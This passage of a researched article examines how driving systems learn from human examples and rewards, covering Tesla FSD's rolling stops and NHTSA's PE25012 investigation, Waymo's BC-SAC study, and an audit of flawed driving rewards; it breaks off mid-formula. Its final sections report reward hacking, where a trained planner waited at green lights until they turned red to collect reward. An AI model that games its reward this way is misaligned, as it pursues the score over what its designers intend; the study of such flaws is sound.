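| Graders accept 90% of full stops and 60% of rolling stops | 14% |
| Graders accept 90% of full stops and 1% of rolling stops | 91% |
| The same, with each full stop counted ten times | 99% |

Mild filtering of training examples barely changes a habit that most drivers share. Rolling stops are so common that even if graders catch 99 in every 100, about a tenth of the remaining examples still contain one.

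The car's behaviour also depends on how the software turns its predictions into actions. If 91% of drivers stop fully at a certain kind of junction and 9% roll through at 5 mph, software that always takes the most probable action would stop fully every time. Software trained to minimise the squared error in speed would aim for the drivers' average of 0.45 mph, so the car would creep over the line without quite stopping. Tesla does not appear to have disclosed which method it uses.

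The grading standard also affects what the network learns. A five-star rating measures whether a passenger enjoyed the ride, so it should filter out hard braking and near misses, which passengers dislike. But few passengers would mark a driver down for rolling through an empty junction or driving slightly over the limit, and some would prefer it. Each clip also shows several habits at once. If a driver speeds while giving a cyclist plenty of room, the clip may earn a good grade for the pass, and the network then learns from the speeding as well.

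Keeping only the clips of full stops creates a subtler problem, because many drivers who stop fully at an all-way stop do so for another car or a pedestrian. A network trained mainly on those clips could learn to stop for other road users instead of the sign, an error known as causal confusion, and would then still roll through empty junctions. In effect, it would have learned the fourth and fifth conditions of the function that Tesla removed in 2022.

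### Removing a habit from a trained network

Tesla removed the coded rolling stop by disabling one function, but a trained network has no equivalent function to disable. The parameters that make the car roll past a stop sign also help it to slow for a junction, judge a gap in traffic, and edge forward at a blind corner until the cameras can see round it. To correct a rolling stop in a trained network, engineers have to change the training examples, retrain the network and find out what else has changed. Extra clips of full stops might lead the car to stop for a sign that faces a different road.

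Engineers can't tell from reading the software whether a retrained car still rolls through stop signs, so they have to test it. Showing with 95% confidence that the car rolls through fewer than one stop sign in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

Engineers could stop the car from copying drivers who roll through stop signs by adding a hand-written check after the network that brakes at the line whenever the car detects a stop sign. Waymo similarly runs a separate check on the paths its model proposes. The stop-sign check would work as long as the car detected the sign. Musk's enthusiasm for having no such code suggests that Tesla preferred to solve the problem through training, at least in 2023.

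Reinforcement learning is another way to train a car to stop fully, because it can penalise crossing the line without stopping however many people do it. Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 mention reinforcement learning but do not specify a reward for full stops or for keeping to the speed limit. Tesla may well use one, but its public statements do not show that rewards have made later versions more law-abiding.

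### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars running FSD, numbered PE25012, on 7 October 2025. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. It counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Ten incidents injured 23 people in total, and none was fatal. Most reports were complaints to the agency. The others came from the media or the crash reports that companies must file under the federal order.

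| Reported behaviour | Company crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered on red, failed to stop fully or stay stopped, or displayed the wrong signal | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entered or tried to enter an opposing lane or a road in the wrong direction | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some reports allege more than one kind of behaviour, so the rows overlap. In all six red-light crashes, the Tesla drove into the junction and collided with other vehicles, and four of these crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely before setting off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

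The agency is mainly asking whether drivers have time to prevent such manoeuvres. According to Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. Many drivers involved in accidents told regulators that the car gave no warning. Both accounts can be true, because a driver may be legally responsible for a car that changes into an oncoming lane and still have almost no time to stop it.

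On 3 December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Tesla asked for more time. It had searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation, but the search returned many unrelated items, and 8,313 records still needed checking by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). That number is therefore a poor guide to how many violations there were. Tesla expected to check about 300 records a day and then analyse ten incidents a week.

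In March 2026 NHTSA moved the deadline for Tesla's answers about tests and software changes to 13 April. NHTSA and Tesla agreed that the answers would cover only FSD (Supervised), so they may not allow a comparison with the older FSD Beta and its coded planner. NHTSA granted a further extension on 20 March. Since then, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the investigation or upgraded it to an engineering analysis, and there does not appear to have been a recall. Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. Tesla made no immediate comment when the investigation opened but updated the software the same week, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reposted by Sina Auto as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

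### Rail crossings and school zones

The December letter added violations at railway crossings to the alleged defect. Six FSD users had told NBC News about problems at crossings, and four supplied videos, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). NBC found seven more videos online, the earliest from June 2023. In another video, from July 2025, a person test-riding a Tesla robotaxi said that the employee in the front seat had to intervene at a crossing. NHTSA raised the matter with Tesla, and in September 2025 Senator Richard Blumenthal and others urged the agency to investigate, citing a growing number of near-collisions.

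On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the lower speed limits that apply in school zones at certain times. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected, including Model Ys and Cybercabs, and lists four incidents and no crashes. Three of the incidents come from videos posted on social media. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

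### Speeding by choice

Tesla has long let owners choose how assertively their cars drive. The coded rolling stop depended on a profile setting, and the 2023 recall covered problems with how the software handled a driver's choice to exceed the posted limit. Days after PE25012 opened, Tesla introduced a profile called "Mad Max". According to Infobae, the car ignores speed limits when the driver selects this profile. A car that speeds in this mode does so because Tesla and the driver chose it, regardless of how people drove in the training clips.

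Tesla has promised in Europe that its cars will not exceed the speed limit by more than 10%, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* (2026). If Tesla can keep that promise, it has a way to cap its cars' speed that does not depend on how fast people drive. The article also describes tests in Belgium and Denmark in which the cars had trouble reading and following speed limits and signs, and one drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen.

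The robotaxis have no driver to choose a profile, so Tesla alone determines how fast they pass a school. Many people speed in school zones, and a network could have learned the habit from them. The car may also have missed a sign whose limit applies only at certain hours, its map may lack those hours, or Tesla may have allowed a margin above the limit. Three videos and a complaint are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

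### Copied habits and other causes

The details in the agency's file do not fit well with the idea that FSD runs red lights because people do. People who run red lights usually do so just after the signal has changed, when they could have braked but kept going. They much more rarely stop at a red light, wait, and then drive across the junction while it is still red.

A misread signal fits the evidence better than a habit copied from human drivers. According to some complaints, the car's display showed the wrong signal, and a car that follows the light for a neighbouring lane would stop and then set off too early. The cluster in Joppa also suggests a problem specific to that junction, perhaps the position of its lights or an error in Tesla's map, because a habit copied from millions of clips should appear at junctions across the country. But the cluster is small, and NHTSA worked with the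 Maryland police on it, so similar clusters elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

Imitation could still cause failures even if the drivers in the data had no bad habits. The policies Codevilla trained by imitation ran most red lights in an unfamiliar town and weather, although the automated driver they learned from had waited at them. A network might learn to start moving when the car in the next lane does, because in the recordings that usually happens on green, and training it on better drivers would not fix this.

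NHTSA had already found cars driving straight on from turn-only lanes before the 2023 recall, when the planner still relied mainly on rules, so cars can make this error without imitating human drivers. Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted at the time that an update could fix all the problems, because the cars relied only on cameras and artificial intelligence. The turn-lane problem reappeared in 2025, after Tesla had replaced the planner, which is consistent with his view but equally consistent with poor maps. The first of the rail-crossing videos also predates the release of version 12, and few drivers habitually ignore a closed crossing. Such crossings are rare in ordinary driving, so if the training data contributed to these failures, a lack of examples is a more likely reason than drivers' habits.

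Incomplete stops at stop signs remain the best evidence that Full Self-Driving copies human drivers' habits, because Tesla executives said that their data contained the habit and that they had to train against it. But NHTSA did not single out stop-sign violations when it opened its investigation, PE25012.

Tesla holds records that could help show whether perception or planning caused these violations. For every crash, NHTSA has requested a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should show how the software classified each signal and sign, whether that conflicted with the map, what path the car planned, and whether the driver pressed a pedal or turned the wheel. If the software classified a red light as green, perception failed. If it classified the light correctly and planned to go anyway, the planner is the most likely cause, although in an end-to-end system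 the path may not depend on the classification that the car displays.

Even complete answers would leave the role of human habits uncertain, since none of the letter's eleven requests mentions training data. (The agency did ask for training examples in its separate investigation of poor visibility.) Only Tesla could test the role of these habits directly, by retraining the network without the clips in which people break a given rule. Outsiders may not even see the timelines. In June 2025 Tesla told NHTSA that its answers about the Austin robotaxis were confidential business information, according to *Tesla under review after robotaxi seen in wrong lane* (Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in crashes with one of the systems reported as engaged, but the public federal records were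 redacted.

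## Waymo's experiment in adding rewards to imitation

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Waymo, Google and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much a reward can improve a policy that imitates human drivers. The researchers trained a policy on both human driving logs and a simple safety reward, and used recorded traffic to compare it with policies that learned from only one of the two.

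### An objective with two terms

The method adds together the objectives of reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_{\theta}(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The first term is the expected discounted reward when the policy $\pi_\theta$ drives, and the second measures how well the policy predicts the human's actions in the logs. The number $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts relative to the rewards.

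The imitation term in the training objective applies only in situations that a human driver got into. If the policy drifts to within 40 centimetres of a parked van and no human driving log contains anything similar, only the reward can train it to move away.

To optimise the first term, the researchers used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and it learns to choose actions with high estimates from the critic, which predicts $Q(s,a)$, the expected total discounted reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. SAC also gives the actor a bonus for varied choices (measured by entropy), so that it keeps trying alternatives. The combined method, BC-SAC, alternates between the two kinds of training, with eight reinforcement learning updates for every imitation update.

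The reward has two parts:

$$r_t=\min(d_{\text{vehicle}}-1,\;0)+\operatorname{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\;-2,\;0)$$

Here $d_{\text{vehicle}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car on the road gets 0 if it is more than a metre from the edge and from any other vehicle. It gets −0.6 per step at 40 centimetres from a parked van, −1 at the edge of the road, and −2 a metre beyond the edge.

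This formula doesn't cover progress, traffic lights or comfort, so a car that stops in an empty lane scores as well as one that completes its route. Lu and colleagues left these to imitation because nobody has a reliable formula for good driving. The policy probably also has to learn most of its foresight from imitation, because the researchers set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.92. If the policy makes 15 decisions a second, which is the sampling rate of the logs, a penalty two seconds away counts for only about 8% of its value.

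### Sorting the scenes by difficulty

The logs came from more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. They were split into 10-second scenes, with 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. The policy received the positions of other road users, the road layout, the traffic lights and the route, but no images. In simulation, the other road users moved as they had in the logs.

Most of these scenes are uneventful, so the researchers ranked a separate collection of 4 million by difficulty. They used a classifier, trained on about 86,000 scenes that people had labelled, to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in a simulation of each scene. The hardest 10% gave 400,000 training scenes and the hardest 1% gave 40,000, with separate test scenes for each.

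The comparison included two imitation methods, plain behaviour cloning and MGAIL. In MGAIL, the policy drives in simulation while a second network learns to tell its driving from a human's, and the policy learns to drive so that the network can't tell the difference. MGAIL therefore trains in closed loop, as BC-SAC does, but has no explicit penalty for a collision.

The table shows the share of test scenes in which the car hit something or left the road, after training on the hardest 10%. The last column gives the distance covered along the route as a share of the human's.

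| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone (SAC) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combination (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's headline result is a reduction of more than 38% in safety events on the hardest scenes, from 4.21% with MGAIL to 2.59% with imitation and rewards combined. The reduction is 55% compared with plain behaviour cloning and 40% compared with reinforcement learning alone. MGAIL is the fairer comparison for judging the reward, because both policies were trained in simulation. But the test set has about 1,200 scenes, so the fall from MGAIL's rate amounts to roughly 20 fewer failures. Each figure is also an average of only three training runs, and MGAIL's varied by about a percentage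 point.

On ordinary scenes, the policy trained with both MGAIL and the reward failed slightly more often than the one trained with MGAIL alone. The gap was wider when both trained on all the scenes (3.35% against 2.48%). None of these policies was close to ready for real roads. A failure in 2.81% of 10-second scenes is about one every six minutes, although the simulation causes some of those failures.

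### Training on the hardest scenes

Choosing the training scenes mattered about as much as adding the reward. These are the failure rates on the hardest 1% of test scenes:

| Method | Trained on all scenes | Trained on hardest 10% | Trained on hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 9.74% | 5.79% | 7.66% |
| MGAIL | 7.28% | 4.21% | 4.24% |
| SAC | 5.29% | 4.33% | 4.15% |
| BC-SAC | 3.72% | 2.59% | 3.61% |

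Behaviour cloning failed 41% less often when trained on the hardest 10% of scenes than on the full set, which had sixteen times as many scenes. The hard scenes came from a different period than the full set, which may explain part of the gain but can't easily explain all of it, because the same policy also improved on the ordinary test scenes. With only the hardest 1%, behaviour cloning got worse again, apparently because it had too few examples to learn normal driving. BC-SAC's safety declined less, but its average progress fell to 75% of the human's and varied widely between runs.

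### Human likeness and the remaining failures

Lu and colleagues judged human likeness mainly by how often each policy chose each steering angle and acceleration. SAC on its own tended to choose extreme values, so the car swerved and accelerated abruptly, while BC-SAC's choices were distributed much like those in the logs. This is a loose test, since a policy could brake as often as people do but at the wrong moments. A clearer drawback is that BC-SAC covered 12% less distance than the human drivers. In a further experiment, a small reward for progress recovered much of that distance without a large loss of safety, but a large reward made the car less safe.

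The researchers also classified failures from a sample of hard scenes, 40 for each method. BC-SAC made fewer of the errors that the reward penalises. It clipped objects with its side 8 times, compared with 16 for MGAIL, and left the road 2 times, compared with 8. But BC-SAC had seven collisions after moving wrongly into another lane, and MGAIL had none. The reward contains no penalty for leaving the lane, so a policy that swerves to keep its distance from one vehicle can end up in front of another.

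In another 15 of BC-SAC's failures, compared with 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed vehicle drove into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Log replay may therefore have understated the benefit of the reward.

### What the human saw and the car cannot

Rewards may also help with a problem that even a perfect copy of a human driver would have. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car in fog that imitates a driver recorded in clear weather, who could see far ahead and drove fast. The car should slow down, but no recording shows that, because the driver never needed to. In such an imitation gap, the demonstrator and the imitator observe different things, and the demonstrator's behaviour is no longer the best choice for the imitator. In a less extreme case, a driver may brake at the sound of a horn that a car without microphones can't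 detect.

In a maze experiment that isolated the problem, the demonstrator always knew where the goal was and walked straight to it, while the imitator could see only its immediate surroundings. The imitator never learned to search, because none of the demonstrations included any searching. Behaviour cloning worked when both had the same view, whether wide or narrow.

Grislain and colleagues limited what a simulated car could observe, for example to a 4-metre radius, and trained it on 152,808 recorded scenes. They compared behaviour cloning alone with behaviour cloning combined with a reward that subtracted 1 for every step in a collision and 1 for every step off the road. The table shows the share of test scenes with at least one such event.

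| What the car observes | Collision, cloning | Collision, with penalty | Off road, cloning | Off road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Circle of 4 metres | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Forward cone of 4 metres | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The penalty reduced collisions, but this is weak evidence that it worked by closing the imitation gap, because it helped the car that observed everything at least as much as the two with restricted views. Grislain and colleagues reply that even the full recording differs from what a human perceives, but penalties and practice in simulation could help without any gap. Their best evidence comes from the car with the forward cone of view. The penalty cut its share of time spent in collision from 5.7% to 3.7% while making its path less like the human's. Cars with the penalty also braked hard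 when something came into view, which is sensible for a car that can see only 4 metres, but which the human drivers had no reason to demonstrate.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by changing the demonstrator, which in the CARLA simulator is a program with perfect knowledge of the traffic. The researchers made it ignore road users outside the student's camera view, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and keep larger margins. The program drove no better after these changes, but a student trained on its driving scored 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes, compared with 22.5 for a student of the same design trained on the same amount of data from the original program. The score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. Developers can't restrict a human driver's senses like this, so those who train on human logs need another source of guidance,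 such as a reward.

### Rewards without a simulator

Offline reinforcement learning applies rewards to existing driving logs, and the policy never drives during training. A formula scores each recorded step, and a critic learns which actions lead to high totals. The difficulty is that the critic may wrongly give a high value to an action that nobody in the logs took, and no trial drive will correct it. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) therefore adds a penalty to the critic's training:

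$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

Both averages are over the driving logs $\mathcal{D}$. The first part is large when any action has a high estimated value, and the second subtracts the value of the action the human took. Keeping the penalty small lowers the estimates for untried actions relative to recorded ones, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The policy therefore stays fairly close to human behaviour, even though there is no separate imitation term.

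*From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared CQL with behaviour cloning on about 200,000 scenes from Waymo's public dataset, using the same type of network for both. The reward favoured following the route and penalised discomfort and closing in on the vehicle ahead. The last penalty begins when a collision is less than 2.5 seconds away, so the critic can learn about danger from logs that contain hardly any crashes. In 1,000 new scenes, the success rate rose from 17.3% with cloning to 54.4% with CQL, and the collision rate fell from 31.1% to 4.1%.

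The size of that gain is partly due to a weak baseline. The cloned policy sometimes drove in circles, even though its input included ten points along the path the human had taken. With CQL, the car neither succeeded nor crashed in about 40% of scenes, so it may have avoided some crashes by making little progress. The study, a preprint by one independent researcher, supports using rewards with recorded data, but its ratios are a poor guide to how much a large developer would gain.

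### Trial and error in reconstructed streets

The policies of Lu, Grislain and Guillen-Perez all received ready-made descriptions of the traffic. Reinforcement learning takes much more computation for a policy that works from camera images. As *OPTED* (2026) explains, reinforcement learning needs a very large number of practice steps, and the simulator has to render new images for every one.

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a faster way of producing those images. The researchers, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, chose 4,305 clips from 2,000 hours of recorded human driving, all showing dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They reconstructed each clip by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A computer can render this cloud quickly from a new position, so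 the policy can leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images.

The policy first learned by imitation, then practised in 3,968 of the reconstructions. Four events led to a penalty and ended the drive: hitting a moving object, hitting a stationary one, straying too far from the human's path, and pointing too far away from the path's direction. The researchers tried different mixes of reinforcement learning and imitation during this practice, then tested the resulting policies in the other 337 scenes.

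| Reinforcement learning steps per imitation step | Scenes with a collision | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 0.238 m |
| 2 to 1 | 13.7% | 0.274 m |
| 4 to 1 | 8.9% | 0.257 m |
| 8 to 1 | 12.5% | 0.323 m |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 0.345 m |

As in Waymo's experiment, the combination beat either method alone. The drop from about 77 collisions to 30 is too large to be luck, but the ratios of 4 to 1 and 8 to 1 differ by only 12 scenes, which could be. The label "reinforcement learning only" is not quite accurate, because that policy also began with imitation and two of its four penalties were for straying from the human's path.

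When the researchers removed the penalty for hitting moving objects and kept the other three, collisions rose to 23.8%, slightly above the rate for imitation alone. Practice in the simulator therefore made the car safer around traffic only when the reward penalised hitting moving objects.

### Traffic that doesn't react, and a balance set by hand

Lu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both name log replay as their main limitation. In one scene shown by Lu and colleagues, the policy trained only on rewards slows down in a junction and the replayed car behind runs into it. RAD's training includes a term that favours acceleration when a collision comes from behind. This makes sense if the following car can't brake, but on a real road, a car trained this way could speed up towards a crossing because another car is close behind.

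Several groups have since made simulated traffic react to the car being trained. *PerlAD* (2026) found that its policy drove better as the share of reactive scenes in training grew. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports up to 27.0% fewer collisions on nuScenes and 79.5% fewer on a denser dataset. These figures are relative to open-loop training, so they include the benefits of both practice and reactive traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) mixes replayed, rule-based and learned road users in up to 196,608 simultaneous simulated worlds, and trains its first policy there without human demonstrations. Waymo now regards reactive simulation as essential for reinforcement learning. It hasn't disclosed whether BC-SAC ever controlled one of its cars.

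The other limit is the need to tune $\lambda$, which sets the balance between imitation and reward. Lu and colleagues chose it by trying different values, and results got worse when either term dominated. No theory gives the right value, and one that works in San Francisco may not suit another city. The researchers suggest making safety an explicit constraint instead, so that developers would not have to trade safety against driving like a human.

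### A rule-based check on a learned planner

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), at Toyota's Woven Planet, had already tried one form of constraint in *SafetyNet*. They trained a planner by imitation on 300 hours of driving and, without changing it, added hand-written rules that check each path before the car follows it. The rules reject any path that the car couldn't physically drive, that runs a red light or stop sign, violates right of way or leaves the road, or that comes too close to where another road user is likely to be. After rejecting a path, the software generates simple alternatives, such as keeping speed, keeping distance or making an emergency stop, and picks the acceptable one closest to the planner's original path.

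Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, with traffic that could brake to avoid a collision but not steer. These are events per 1,000 miles:

| | Planner alone | Planner with check |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The collision count includes coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the road. Many of the planner's errors were simple, such as cutting corners and treating buses as though they were the size of cars. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic. The researchers blame this on the artificially displaced examples they had added to prevent drift, a remedy ChauffeurNet also used.

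The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers, and the check overrode the planner for about 7.9% of the time. That distance is too short to measure safety, but the figure shows how often the planner needed correcting in real traffic.

SafetyNet's 95% reduction isn't comparable with Waymo's 38%, because SafetyNet started from a much worse planner and counted events over ordinary driving, while Waymo measured its reduction on the hardest scenes, against a stronger form of imitation. Engineers can read SafetyNet's rules and know that the software will reject any path that it recognises as running a red light, an assurance that training with rewards doesn't provide. But SafetyNet's check still depends on perception and on forecasts of what others will do. In one simulated failure, the planner had brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming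 vehicle suddenly changed speed, and by then no alternative path left a comfortable gap. A policy that had learned from penalties to keep its distance might not have driven so close to the line.

Waymo combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and the delivery-robot company Nuro has tried another way of doing so. In Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues' *CIMRL* (2024), imitation models propose several paths and a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses among them. A separate network estimates each path's risk, and the software discards any path whose risk exceeds a set limit. If none remains, a recovery policy takes over. In simulation, the system collided less often than the imitation model that proposed its paths, but left the road slightly more often. Nuro has also driven it on public roads, but published only selected examples and no crash or intervention rates.

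## An audit of the rewards used to train driving systems

In Waymo's experiment, the reward could leave out progress and comfort because the policy also imitated human drivers. When researchers train a car by reinforcement learning alone, the reward has to cover everything they want from the car, and badly chosen weights can make dangerous driving score well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 published papers and found flaws in nearly all of them.

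### Eight checks

The researchers, mostly from Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for self-driving at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from respected driving venues. They chose 10 of these 19 papers for closer study, arbitrarily by their own account, and asked those papers' authors for missing details. A reward that fails any of the first four checks below has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

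| Check | Problem it looks for | Papers with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19, arguably 15 |
| Preference order | A drive that ends in a crash outscores staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | A car that crashes more often than a drunk teenager outscores a parked one | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained cars exploit the reward | No blatant case, one mild one |
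| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms penalise the same result | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove well | All 8 whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or the training set-up | 9 of 10 |

The second and third checks cover nine papers because a collision seemed impossible in the tenth paper's task.

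Tuning reward weights by trial and error fits them to one algorithm, one length of training and one set of scenes. The same weights may work badly elsewhere, and they give the algorithm they were tuned on an unfair advantage in later comparisons. Researchers have since automated the process. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes candidate rewards for a racing game, and a second model compares videos of the cars trained on them. A person then comments on the best car before the next round.

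### Comparing a crash with staying parked

For the second and third checks, Knox and colleagues estimated the total reward $G$ for a drive that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. They then looked for the success rate $p$ at which driving and parking score the same:

$$p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}=G_{\text{parked}}$$

In seven of the nine papers this equation has no sensible solution, because even the drive that crashes scores higher than staying parked. One of the seven concerns a racing video game, where that may be acceptable. Another is the 2017 CARLA simulator paper, whose reward gave 1 point per metre of progress. According to the audit, it deducted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car and 2 for swerving fully out of the lane. Crashing halfway along a 1 km route therefore earned about 501 points, compared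 with none for staying parked.

The other two rewards did rank parking above a certain crash. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for turning at junctions gave 1 point for getting through, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. The three totals are 0.8, −10.1 and −1, so $p$ is about 0.83. A car that crashed on one turn in seven would still outscore a parked one. The strictest reward, from Cai and colleagues' 2019 system LeTS-Drive, breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km. (The audit's appendix prints a crash total of −516 for LeTS-Drive, but its final figure matches the −2,342 that the reward formula gives.)

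These estimates ignore discounting and rely on guesses about route length and speed. The conclusion probably still holds, because Knox and colleagues put the break-even crash rate for even the strictest reward at 2,000 times their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

### The penalty that would match a human driver

A simpler reward makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a car gets 1 point per kilometre and −100 per crash. If it crashes once every $D$ kilometres, its average score per kilometre is

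$$1-\frac{100}{D}$$

With a reward of 1 point per kilometre and a penalty of 100 points per crash, a parked car scores 0, and any car that crashes less than once every 100 km scores higher. At 1 point per kilometre, the break-even distance in kilometres always equals the penalty in points.

By the audit's figures, a drunk teenager drives very roughly 2,000 km per police-reported crash, which is about 2,000 times 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues assumed that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would cover about 75,000 km. The crash penalty would have to be about 75,000 points instead of 100 to rank every car that crashes more often than that below a parked one. Even this is a low standard, because 16- and 17-year-olds crash more per kilometre than any other age group in the comparison.

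The penalty also affects cars that are already well above the break-even point. Suppose a car could gain 10 extra points by driving more aggressively and covering 60 km in an hour instead of 50. With a penalty of 100, this raises its expected score if the chance of a crash in that hour goes up by less than 10 percentage points. With a penalty of 75,000, the increase must be less than about 1 in 7,500.

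### Why a large penalty can stop a car from learning

Designers have a practical reason to choose small penalties, since reinforcement learning has to improve an untrained policy that may crash every 200 metres. The table shows the average score per kilometre at three stages of training, again with 1 point awarded per kilometre.

| Distance between crashes | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 75,000 |
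|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 km | 0.5 | −499 | −374,999 |
| 1,000 km | 1.0 | 0.9 | −74 |
| 150,000 km | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With either of the larger penalties, the beginner can improve its score most easily by driving less, and standing still raises the score to 0. A policy that has stopped moving gets no more practice, so it may never learn to drive well enough to score above 0. Standing still is then a local optimum, meaning that every small change from it lowers the score although a much better policy exists. A car might avoid this outcome by first learning on empty streets, where it hardly ever crashes.

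Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, which imitation can provide. Alternatively, designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. Either way, the final reward would still be lower for a reckless car than for a parked one.

### Reward shaping and its loopholes

Many designers add points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. This practice, called reward shaping, gives the policy feedback at every step instead of only when the car arrives or crashes. The rewards in the audit included penalties for changing lanes, for steering away from straight ahead and for having the turn signal on. Each penalty discourages good driving in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes lowers the reward for moving away from a driver who is weaving.

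Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. The standard one, published by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, gives every situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and pays only for the change when the car moves to the next situation $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\Phi$ is higher closer to the destination, the car earns points for approaching and loses them for turning back. Without discounting, a full circle earns no net points. If the reward gave points for approaching but deducted none for turning back, the car could collect points on every lap. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed a guarantee of this kind.

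Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025, *CaRL*) found several loopholes in the reward for Roach, a reinforcement-learning planner from 2021, when they retrained it in the CARLA simulator. The reward adds up points for matching a target speed, position and direction that hand-written rules calculate. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns all the speed points at every step without risking a collision. Some policies therefore learned to wait at green lights until they turned red. Most stopped doing this as training continued, but even a fully trained car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, presumably to make it more likely that the light would turn red before it got there.

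The reward for position caused a different fault. The lane is chosen in advance, and the drive ends if the car strays 3.5 metres from it. On multi-lane roads, Roach therefore changed lanes at fixed places regardless of traffic, and often hit another car. Rewards for comfort can also be exploited, because a car that stays still gives the smoothest ride.

### CaRL's simpler reward

Jaeger and colleagues replaced these terms with a reward based on how much of the route the car completes:

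$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

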